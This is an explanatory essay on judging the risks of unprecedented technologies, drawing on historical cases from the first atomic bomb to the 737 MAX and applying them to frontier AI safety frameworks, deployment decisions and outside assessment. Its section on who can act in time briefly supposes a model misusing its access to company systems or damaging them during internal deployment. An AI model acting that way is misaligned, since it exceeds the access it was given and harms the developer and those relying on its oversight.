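# How a developer should judge the risks of a transformative technology that has no precedent

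## What does it mean to judge a risk that has no precedent?

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a technology is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. For technologies in everyday use, analysts usually start from a track record, the observed outcomes of earlier use of the same or a closely similar technology, from which they can estimate a failure rate. A developer is the company or institution that builds a technology and decides whether to train, use or release it. Sometimes the developer has no track record to consult. Physicists faced this problem with the first nuclear weapons, as did biologists with the first spliced genes. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face a version of it whenever they train a new model by fitting it to very large amounts of data.

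### From counted failures to a number

The entry *Risk* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five common senses of the word. Two matter most to a developer. One is the probability of an unwanted event, and the other is that probability multiplied by a measure of severity, such as the number of deaths. Many disciplines now treat the second as the standard meaning.

With a track record, we can estimate both the probability of a failure and the harm it does by counting. Suppose operators have used a type of valve 20,000 times and it has stuck 10 times, or once in every 2,000 uses. If each stuck valve has injured two people on average, a plant that plans 5,000 uses should expect 2.5 failures and five injuries. This works even if nobody understands why the valve sticks, as long as there are enough past uses and future uses resemble them.

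Before a new technology has been used, its observed failure rate is zero failures divided by zero uses, which is undefined. The first few uses help little, because a few uses without a failure are compatible with a wide range of failure rates.

The economist Frank Knight described the difficulty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which separated three kinds of probability. A gambler can calculate the chance of a six from the die alone. An insurer has to work out the chance of a fire by counting fires across many similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because there are too few similar cases to count, and so relies on what Knight called an estimate. The manufacturer also judges how far to trust that estimate, and Knight thought that action depended as much on this confidence as on the estimate itself.

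Knight also noted that nothing is absolutely unique, so one can always find a class of past cases by accepting a loose enough resemblance. The danger is picking a bad class. In an example he borrowed, American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States. This was not evidence of a healthy climate, because soldiers differ from the general population in age, sex and occupation.

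### Three things a developer may not know

A developer may know what could go wrong but have no idea how likely it is. Decision theorists call a choice with known probabilities a decision "under risk" and a choice without them a decision "under uncertainty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a component with long, well-documented use, whose failure rate an engineer can treat as known. Experts' guesses about a new type of component, by contrast, need continual updating. When the probability is unknown, an honest estimate is often a range, such as "between 0.1 and 0.4", which may be too wide to guide a decision.

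The size of the harm can be just as hard to estimate, even in mature fields. *Keep it complex* (Stirling, 2010) looked at 63 studies that put a cost on the health and environmental damage from different energy technologies. Many of the studies gave tiny margins of error or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude, enough to support almost any ranking of the technologies. Size is even harder to foresee when it depends on how people use an invention. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of smartphones, whose effects on road safety and on adolescents came from habits that formed around the device.

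An assessment can also leave out harms that nobody has listed, and its probability estimates then don't cover them. Stirling calls this condition ignorance, in which "we don't know what we don't know", and cites the halogenated hydrocarbons, chemicals that seemed inert but turned out to damage the ozone layer. Stirling adds that dissenting scientists had warned of some of these harms early on, but the formal assessments had not taken up their warnings.

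Engineers can guard against dangers they cannot quantify. They build bridges to carry two or three times the heaviest load they predict, and they place several barriers between a hazard and the public. But multiplying the barriers' chances of failure can understate the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-billion chance that all three fail, which ignores the possibility that a single fire destroys them all.

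### Four substitutes for a track record

Theory is the oldest substitute for precedent. An astronomer can use the laws of gravity and a few measurements to estimate whether an asteroid will strike the Earth, without ever having seen one do so. Theory's great strength is that it lets us assess events that would be too harmful to observe even once.

Its weakness is that the theory, or the reasoning built on it, may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows. Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". The full probability is then

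P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in a million from the possible flaw alone. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

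Ord and colleagues support their estimate of the chance of a flaw with an analysis of biomedical papers, which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones get. This is a rough but useful guide to safety arguments. Their figure for the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is only a supposition, and the total depends on it. If that chance is one in 100,000 instead, the total falls to roughly one in 90 million, still eleven times the reported figure. Almost any change to an estimate of one in a billion would raise it, although a flaw could also mean the true risk is lower. They recommend adding a second argument, independent of the first, so that both would have to fail together.

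When a technology has no precedent, people turn most readily to analogy. Analogy works because many new technologies cause harm in familiar ways. A factory using an entirely new process may still emit pollutants whose effects chemists understand. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits this continuity with most of the successes of environmental and safety regulation in the forty years before the article's publication. Analogy fails when the new technology differs from the old in a way that matters to the risk. In disputes over possible catastrophes from gene splicing and particle colliders, according to the same article, comparisons with better-known processes gave at best very weak upper limits on the probability.

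Tests before use let a developer provoke failures without injuring anyone, but testers can only try conditions that they think of and can reproduce. Before airbags became common in cars around 1990, engineers ran laboratory crashes with dummies representing people of many builds, including infants and pregnant women, and changed the design in response. Airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries on the road, most of them minor. Engineers then studied real accidents and reduced the number and severity of the injuries, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts.

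In a limited trial, a small number of people use the technology under supervision. This exposes it to real conditions that a laboratory misses, and few people suffer if something goes wrong. But a small trial will probably miss a rare harm, and it limits the damage only if the harm stays where the trial is. An escaped organism or a copied computer program can spread beyond the trial, unlike a defective airbag, which injures only the people in one car.

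A developer normally uses several of these together. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, and it can draw on all four. As with the valves, if the theory, the analogy and the tests all rest on the same mistaken assumption, their agreement adds very little to the safety case.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Trials and early use bring knowledge, but they take time, and a technology becomes harder to change as it spreads. The British scholar David Collingridge made this problem the centre of his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily alter or stop a technology early on, but do not yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the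 dilemma of control*).

A technology becomes harder to change through what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on it, people arrange their habits around it, and firms that have invested in it resist change. He measured the problem by "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure all raise that cost, and he found them in cases as different as high-rise housing, nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

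Collingridge gave advice for living with the dilemma and did not conclude that control is hopeless. Genus and Stirling stress that most writers who cite the dilemma neglect this advice. Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies in which people can find mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. Where nobody knows the cost of control in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if the choice turns out badly.

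Collingridge's dilemma is a real problem, but it is more severe for some technologies than for others. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, found that it rests on assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to intervene, and that Collingridge never said precisely what counts as "early" or "late". They also worried that his advice, taken strictly, could mean no new technologies. The history of civil aviation is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how regulators and airlines achieved a very good safety record there, despite complex systems and accidents that are rare but severe.

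### How far frontier AI fits the description

The risks of frontier AI are hard to judge in advance for several reasons. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so its harms depend heavily on what people choose to do with it, which is the hardest part to foresee. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists artificial intelligence among technologies so loosely defined that a single label covers many different activities and risks. Evaluations before release also do not always predict how a model behaves in the world, according to CADE's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. The report, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*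 explains this dilemma in terms close to Collingridge's: acting slowly may expose citizens to harm, but acting without technical understanding may produce bad policy.

The fit is loose in one important respect, because every model has predecessors. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI recalls that it once expected a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. It held back its GPT-2 model at first partly for that reason. It now sees each system as one point in a series, so that experience with the current model helps to make the next one safe. If that is right, a developer does have something like a track record, in Knight's loose sense of a class of similar cases.

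It is unclear how closely past cases resemble new ones. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. For example, a thousand safe uses of a model that cannot plan a cyberattack are weak evidence that a model that can plan one is safe. So it seems better to ask whether a capability is new than whether a model is new.

Company policies take roughly this approach. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve companies' policies in the December 2025 version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and found such thresholds in nine. The dangers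 the policies name most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. People have built biological weapons and mounted cyberattacks before, so a developer can at least reason about those dangers by analogy, but it has much less to draw on when judging machines that do the work of AI researchers. OpenAI's framework defines its highest threshold, "Critical", as covering abilities that create a new kind of route to severe harm "with no ready precedent".

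### The decisions a developer faces

A developer has to judge the risks of each model several times, with different evidence each time. Before training, it has only theory and the behaviour of earlier models. OpenAI's framework reflects this by requiring safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it.

Once a model exists, the company must decide whether to deploy it internally, which means using it inside the company before or without a public release. The company can now test the model, but the model can also cause harm if staff give it real tasks and access to real systems. The company must then decide whether to release it to a few users. OpenAI mentions limiting access to trusted users and constrained environments, and releasing tools or discoveries that the AI produced while withholding the AI itself. Wide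 release provides the most information but exposes the most people, and its forms differ greatly in how much control the company keeps. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies.

Companies often link these choices through iterative deployment, releasing a system in steps and using what they observe at one step to inform the safeguards and the decision for the next. The approach depends on course correction, which means pausing, restricting, withdrawing or changing a system after a problem appears. A developer can also pause before any problem appears if its safeguards are not ready. Of the twelve policies METR compared, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

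A developer deciding whether to pause or proceed can err by holding back a harmless system or by going ahead with a dangerous one. Scientists usually put the burden of proof on whoever claims that an effect exists, which keeps false claims out of textbooks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this standard need not govern practical decisions, and gives the example of an aircraft engine that might have a serious defect. It is better to delay the flight and find the engine sound than to take off and find it defective. Few cases are as clear, since delay can also deprive people of benefits. Still, a developer that waits for scientific proof of danger before acting has chosen to risk going ahead with a dangerous system rather than risk holding back a harmless one.

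The developer nearly always makes the first judgement, in a self-assessment of how dangerous its technology is and whether its safeguards suffice. It may publish its evidence and conclusions in a risk report. An outside assessor, a person or body that is not part of the developer, may examine the models, the company's practices or the risk report. An embedded assessor is an outside assessor who works inside the company, with access to internal systems and staff. Outside assessors' written assessments may be published with redactions, meaning that information has been removed at the developer's request.

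## How did earlier developers judge dangers nobody had met before?

Other developers assessed their own unfamiliar technology before frontier AI companies did, and some left documents that show how they reasoned. Physicists building the atomic bomb asked whether it could set fire to the air. Biologists asked whether spliced genes could start an epidemic, and collider physicists asked whether their machines could destroy the Earth. Nobody had observed any of these disasters. The organisations behind the Space Shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX had far more experience, yet they misjudged the dangers of their own craft more badly.

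### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the air?

An atomic bomb heats the air around it so much that nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the bomb, worried that this energy might fuse more nitrogen and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. They satisfied themselves that it would not, and exploded the first bomb in New Mexico in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in the Los Alamos weapons laboratory's report LA-602, dated August 1946. It is unclear how closely the report follows the wartime reasoning.

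The three physicists compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. In one version, they assumed that every collision caused a reaction. Even then, the losses always exceeded the gains, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin shrank at higher temperatures, but only bombs much larger than any then planned could have produced them.

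Overstating every doubtful quantity was a sound way to reason with poor data, because the conclusion could still be safe even if many of the estimates were wrong. But this method only covers the mechanism in the calculation. Konopinski and his colleagues admitted that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work because their argument had no satisfactory basis in experiment.

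Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck in an interview published in 1959 that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the calculated chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that it came out slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), found nothing in LA-602 from which anyone could derive such a figure. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large.

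So the physics was much better than the risk estimate that came to represent it. Compton also seems to have decided on his own how much risk to humanity was acceptable, and wartime secrecy meant that only people inside the project could check his decision or the physics. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, confirmed the physics by calculating that no nuclear explosion could start a spreading reaction in the Earth's air or oceans.

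Weapons physicists did less well with the Castle Bravo test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons (million tons of TNT equivalent), but the actual yield was 15. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the underlying theory but had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The Bravo designers were trying to predict the most likely yield, whereas LA-602 looked for the worst case. A best estimate can easily be too low by a factor of two or more, so it is a poor basis for deciding how far away people need to be.

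### A voluntary pause in gene splicing

In recombinant DNA research, scientists join DNA from different organisms and put it into cells, often bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg lectured at a summer school in Sicily on joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that about eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. One fear was that bacteria carrying such genes might escape from a laboratory and spread among people.

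Berg then led a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which published a letter in three scientific journals in July 1974 asking researchers everywhere to voluntarily stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, the first involved making self-copying DNA that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the second involved joining such DNA to genes from tumour viruses and other animal viruses. The committee also warned that nobody should lightly undertake a third kind, which put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but it did not ask for a halt. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the letter's signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered gene cloning.

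The scientists had no evidence that the work had harmed anyone. They reasoned by analogy with known viruses and drug-resistant bacteria. They used the pause to organise a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Beforehand, working groups assessed the hazards of work with plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange), animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. Nearly everyone at the conference accepted that the containment for each experiment should match its estimated risk. Containment could be physical, using sealed cabinets and controlled laboratories, or biological, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Most research could then resume, but the participants agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments.

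The researchers were mostly judging their own field, but they did not make the final decisions. The National Academy of Sciences' executive committee approved the conference's conclusions in May 1975, according to the academy's *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued detailed rules in 1976. It began to relax them in 1978, as laboratories gained experience and tests suggested that the weakened bacteria were not dangerous.

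Asilomar is the most encouraging of the five cases. The researchers stopped early, when stopping was easy, and chose precautions that they could later loosen. Collingridge recommended much the same for any technology whose effects are still unclear. It's less clear how well the researchers judged the risk. No epidemic followed, which could mean that the containment worked or that most of the experiments were harmless all along. The organisers also confined the agenda largely to laboratory accidents and set aside deliberate misuse.

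### Cosmic rays as a natural precedent

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before it opened, the physicist Frank Wilczek drew attention in a public letter to a hypothetical danger from strangelets, small lumps of matter containing "strange" quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might pull in ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter, growing until it consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this implausible, but newspapers took up the story. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report.

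In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory. A disaster would require four separate conditions, each of which they thought unlikely. They also looked for a precedent in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei like those in a collider and have been striking the Moon for billions of years. The Moon has undergone roughly 10²⁸ relevant collisions between iron nuclei without turning into strange matter, while RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

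The comparison is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a Moon that is standing still, so anything it creates flies onward at great speed and may break up. Two beams that meet head-on can leave their products almost at rest, where a dangerous one would have time to grow. A group at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If such collisions could create dangerous strangelets, some would be slow enough to drift into new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. The group used the number of supernovae that astronomers see to calculate that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth over ten years was below one in 50 million.

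*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that CERN could have benefited from a delay at RHIC, which makes CERN's reassurance about RHIC more credible. But CERN was also planning its own heavy-ion experiments, and a finding against RHIC would have raised questions about those.

Kent mainly criticised how the two groups interpreted their limits. The world's population was then about six billion, so a one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so this limit on its own could not show that the collider was safe. The first version of the Brookhaven report described even a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The four physicists withdrew this wording after Kent objected. But the US government had already approved the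 experiments, partly because of the original report, and Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

Kent stressed that the figures for RHIC were upper limits, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. In their revised report, Jaffe and colleagues stressed that they found the theory convincing on its own. Kent accepted that this argument might be defensible, but it was not the one they had first made to the public. The more lasting problem was that nobody had settled beforehand how small the risk needed to be. Kent wanted that limit agreed well before any such experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the outcome.

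### A second collider, and a second opinion

CERN faced similar questions about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008. By then public concern had moved to microscopic black holes, which the LHC might create according to some theories with extra dimensions of space. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but no experiment had detected it.

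CERN's management commissioned a safety review from five physicists, four of whom worked in CERN's own theory division. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. They also recognised that black holes made by cosmic rays would move faster than any made by the LHC, so those with no electric charge might pass straight through the Earth. But a white dwarf, an extremely dense burnt-out star, would stop them. If such black holes grew quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

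This was a much better argument than one that depended on Hawking radiation alone, because it still works if Hawking was wrong. The CERN Council, the laboratory's governing body, also asked for a second opinion. A panel of five physicists examined the review and the technical paper behind it, and the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* fully endorsed the conclusions. CERN reports that the committee's 20 outside members all agreed. They were independent of CERN's management but had close ties to particle physics, and their report covered the physics but not how much risk would be acceptable.

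Both colliders have now run for years without a disaster, but the RHIC measurements are more informative than that record because they gave some direct evidence about the LHC. The Scientific Policy Committee noted that particles at RHIC appeared in the proportions expected from a simple heat-based model, and that under the same model, strangelets are even less likely at the LHC's higher energies.

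### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Some physicists have quoted extremely small risks. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five LHC reviewers, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a number can't be the whole risk under the formula of Ord and colleagues, which includes the chance that the safety argument is flawed. In their example, that chance raised a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in a million. Almost all of that total comes from the possible flaw, so replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ would hardly change it.

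To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues break an argument into three parts. The theory may be wrong, the model that applies the theory may leave something out, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculations. The chance that the whole argument is sound is then

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. Lord Kelvin estimated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, and he was wrong because the theory was incomplete. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. Calculations can also fail because of trivial mistakes. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

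Long arguments give more opportunities for error. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the CERN group's supernova argument for RHIC. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is more than 100,000 times the group's upper limit on the risk of disaster.

RHIC's safety case had a gap. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if such disasters often destroyed planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held, but RHIC had been running for five years before anyone fixed the argument.

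Applying the formula to the LHC is harder. Suppose society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the risk of disaster if it is, must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the risk given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument.

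The formula's weakness is that nobody knows how likely the disaster is if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in the argument doesn't make the disaster likely. Jaffe and colleagues argued that the odd assumptions that would undermine the evidence from the Moon would not make a dangerous strangelet any easier to produce. If so, the risk given a flaw could be far below 0.15%, and the collider would pass easily. The formula is therefore more useful for directing effort than for producing a final number. Once an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, having other people look for mistakes in it is better than refining the estimate to one in a trillion.

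Ord and colleagues recommended that others repeat the calculations, and that one team try to assess the risk objectively while a second tries to demonstrate danger, with each criticising the other's work. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, another critique of the collider reviews, also called for a devil's advocate. Separate arguments help too, but only when they don't share assumptions. Kent observed that the cosmic-ray limits for RHIC relied partly on the theory they were meant to back up.

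### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its solid-fuel booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers at NASA, the US space agency, put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in about 300 years of daily launches.

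Yet a range safety officer had relevant data, having counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets carried no crew, and wrote that the chance of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". NASA's managers faced the problem Knight described, of choosing a class of past cases, but they threw out an unwelcome class without replacing it with a better one.

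Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000. At the engineers' rate, it was about 22%. The fleet eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate was close.

NASA also misread the warnings from its own flights. Gas had scorched O-rings on earlier missions, in one case eroding a ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge has no safety margin, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The damage to the O-rings varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood, so it could easily have been worse the next time.

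He found that the rules for the main engines had loosened in the same way. NASA's first rule required two sample engines to run for twice the permitted time without failing, and the aviation authorities counted any cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades cracked, NASA set the permitted time at the point when the earliest cracks had appeared, and began to count only a broken blade as a failure. Officials could give a reason for each change, and none looked reckless on its own.

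The shuttle's software was in much better shape. A separate group tested every new version as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. The same agency could judge one part of its vehicle carefully and another part badly. Much of the difference seems to have come from having people whose job was to find faults.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as an update of an airliner that had been in use for almost fifty years. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the nose was too high. Boeing let MCAS act on a single sensor's reading. It judged this acceptable because it assumed pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within seconds.

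The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. A US House of Representatives committee found in a 2020 report that important FAA staff never fully understood the change. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

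In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off Boeing's MCAS software on a Lion Air 737 MAX, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. FAA analysts then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency told airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors.

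Delegation can't be the whole explanation, because the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer. The arrangement worked badly here because the outside checkers depended on Boeing to tell them what was new. The 737's excellent record was evidence about the parts of the aircraft that had not changed, but not about MCAS, which was new.

### What do the five cases have in common?

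In all five cases, the people who built the technology or worked in the same field made the first judgement, and most of those who checked it came from the same organisation or profession. This didn't always lead to bad answers. LA-602 exaggerated every danger that could not be measured, the Asilomar scientists limited exposure while they learned, and the LHC reviewers found evidence in white dwarfs that did not depend on an untested theory. In the two fatal misjudgements, in spaceflight and aviation, NASA and the FAA had direct warnings from earlier flights but found reasons to let flights continue.

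Five cases, scored as three successes and two failures, are too few to show that self-assessment works 60% of the time. Even if someone had picked them at random from all past self-assessments, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

These cases are also not a random sample. Historians and investigators write about self-assessments that ended in disaster or a famous dispute, and rarely about the many that ended uneventfully. The score also depends on how one counts. Castle Bravo could count as a separate failure, and the shuttle's engineers were right while its managers were wrong. A good outcome may not reflect good judgement, since a harmless technology turns out safe however badly its developer assessed it. And for dangers that could destroy the Earth, the observed success rate must be 100%, because nobody would survive to record a failure.

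## Why should the developer be the judge, and why might it judge badly?

Five cases cannot settle whether a developer should judge its own technology, so we also need to consider the arguments. Supporters of self-assessment point to the developer's knowledge, its ability to act quickly, its duty to the people it endangers, and the shortage of outsiders who could do the job. These are good reasons for a developer to examine its own technology, but much weaker reasons for making it the only judge.

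### The developer knows the system best

According to this argument, the people who understand a technology best should judge its risks, and the developer's staff understand it best, so the developer should be the judge.

The second premise is largely true of frontier AI. A company's staff chose the training data, saw which tests the model failed, and know how the safeguards work. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, credits internal teams with "deep knowledge of their systems and development processes". Outsiders usually have far less information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. These sources rarely show exactly how a company ran its tests or whether it withheld bad results.

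But outsiders know less partly because companies choose what to show them. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share sensitive information, under strict terms, with financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories. A developer that withholds its evidence therefore has a weak case for excluding outsiders because they know less.

The first premise is also too simple, because someone can know how a model works without knowing what harm it could do. A virologist may be better able than the model's engineers to judge whether its answers would help someone make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outside assessors can be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified fields, where a developer may lack data or expertise.

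### Only the developer can act in time

A model can cause harm before its release. Someone could steal it during training, or it could misuse its access to company systems during internal deployment. Only the developer's staff are present then, so the developer has to judge the risks.

In an emergency, the developer should plainly be the judge. If a model starts to damage the company's systems at night, the staff on duty have to stop it without waiting for an outside committee to meet. But the need for speed is a weaker reason to let the developer decide alone when to start something, because companies plan training runs and internal deployments in advance, which leaves time for a second opinion. The law could let a developer stop a model on its own authority and still require somebody else's agreement before a training run or internal deployment goes ahead.

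### Whoever creates a risk should examine it

Another argument is that an AI developer has a moral duty to judge the risks. It creates a danger for other people, and anyone who does that owes it to them to find out how serious the danger is.

In *Safety and Health at Work*, a British government committee under Lord Robens applied this principle to workplaces (Robens et al., 1972). It placed the main responsibility for reducing accidents on "those who create the risks and those who work with them", because Britain already had nearly 500 sets of detailed safety regulations and inspectors could not keep watch over hundreds of thousands of workplaces. When factory inspectors followed 140 construction sites for six months, they traced only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches of the rules. The committee thought that too much regulation encouraged people to leave safety to the state,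 and it called for "a more effectively self-regulating system".

The committee's report led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. According to History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*, admirers still call the changes transformational, while critics call the thinking behind them naive.

The Robens committee trusted companies less with some dangers. Where a company stored enough explosive or toxic material for an accident to devastate a neighbourhood, the committee wanted licences, a specialist unit of government inspectors, and powers to require official approval before the company introduced a new type of installation. It also proposed that the makers of new chemicals should have a legal duty to test them and send information about them to a national authority. The makers would not have the final say, because the authority's expert advisers could investigate doubtful cases.

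Frontier AI is much closer to the new chemicals than to ordinary workplaces. Only a dozen or so companies have published frontier AI safety frameworks, so outsiders could examine all of them. An accident could also hurt people far outside the company. Robens and colleagues wanted employees to take part in safety decisions, but most of the people a frontier model could harm do not work for its developer.

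### Few outsiders could do the job

Developers must judge for themselves because few people outside the companies are competent to assess frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards made their results hard to compare.

Brundage and colleagues also want many more qualified assessors. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI models, whereas the Forum's members are the companies being assessed. Since the two groups have different interests, their agreement that assessors are scarce is fairly credible. But the shortage need not be permanent. Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors and expanding the supply quickly, and in the meantime the few existing assessors could concentrate on the most dangerous models.

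All four arguments are about who should do the work of assessment. A restaurant has to check its own kitchen because inspectors cannot be there every day, but nobody concludes that it should award its own hygiene rating. To justify making the developer the only judge, one would also have to show that a second judge would add nothing or do more harm than good.

### Limited sight and conflicting incentives

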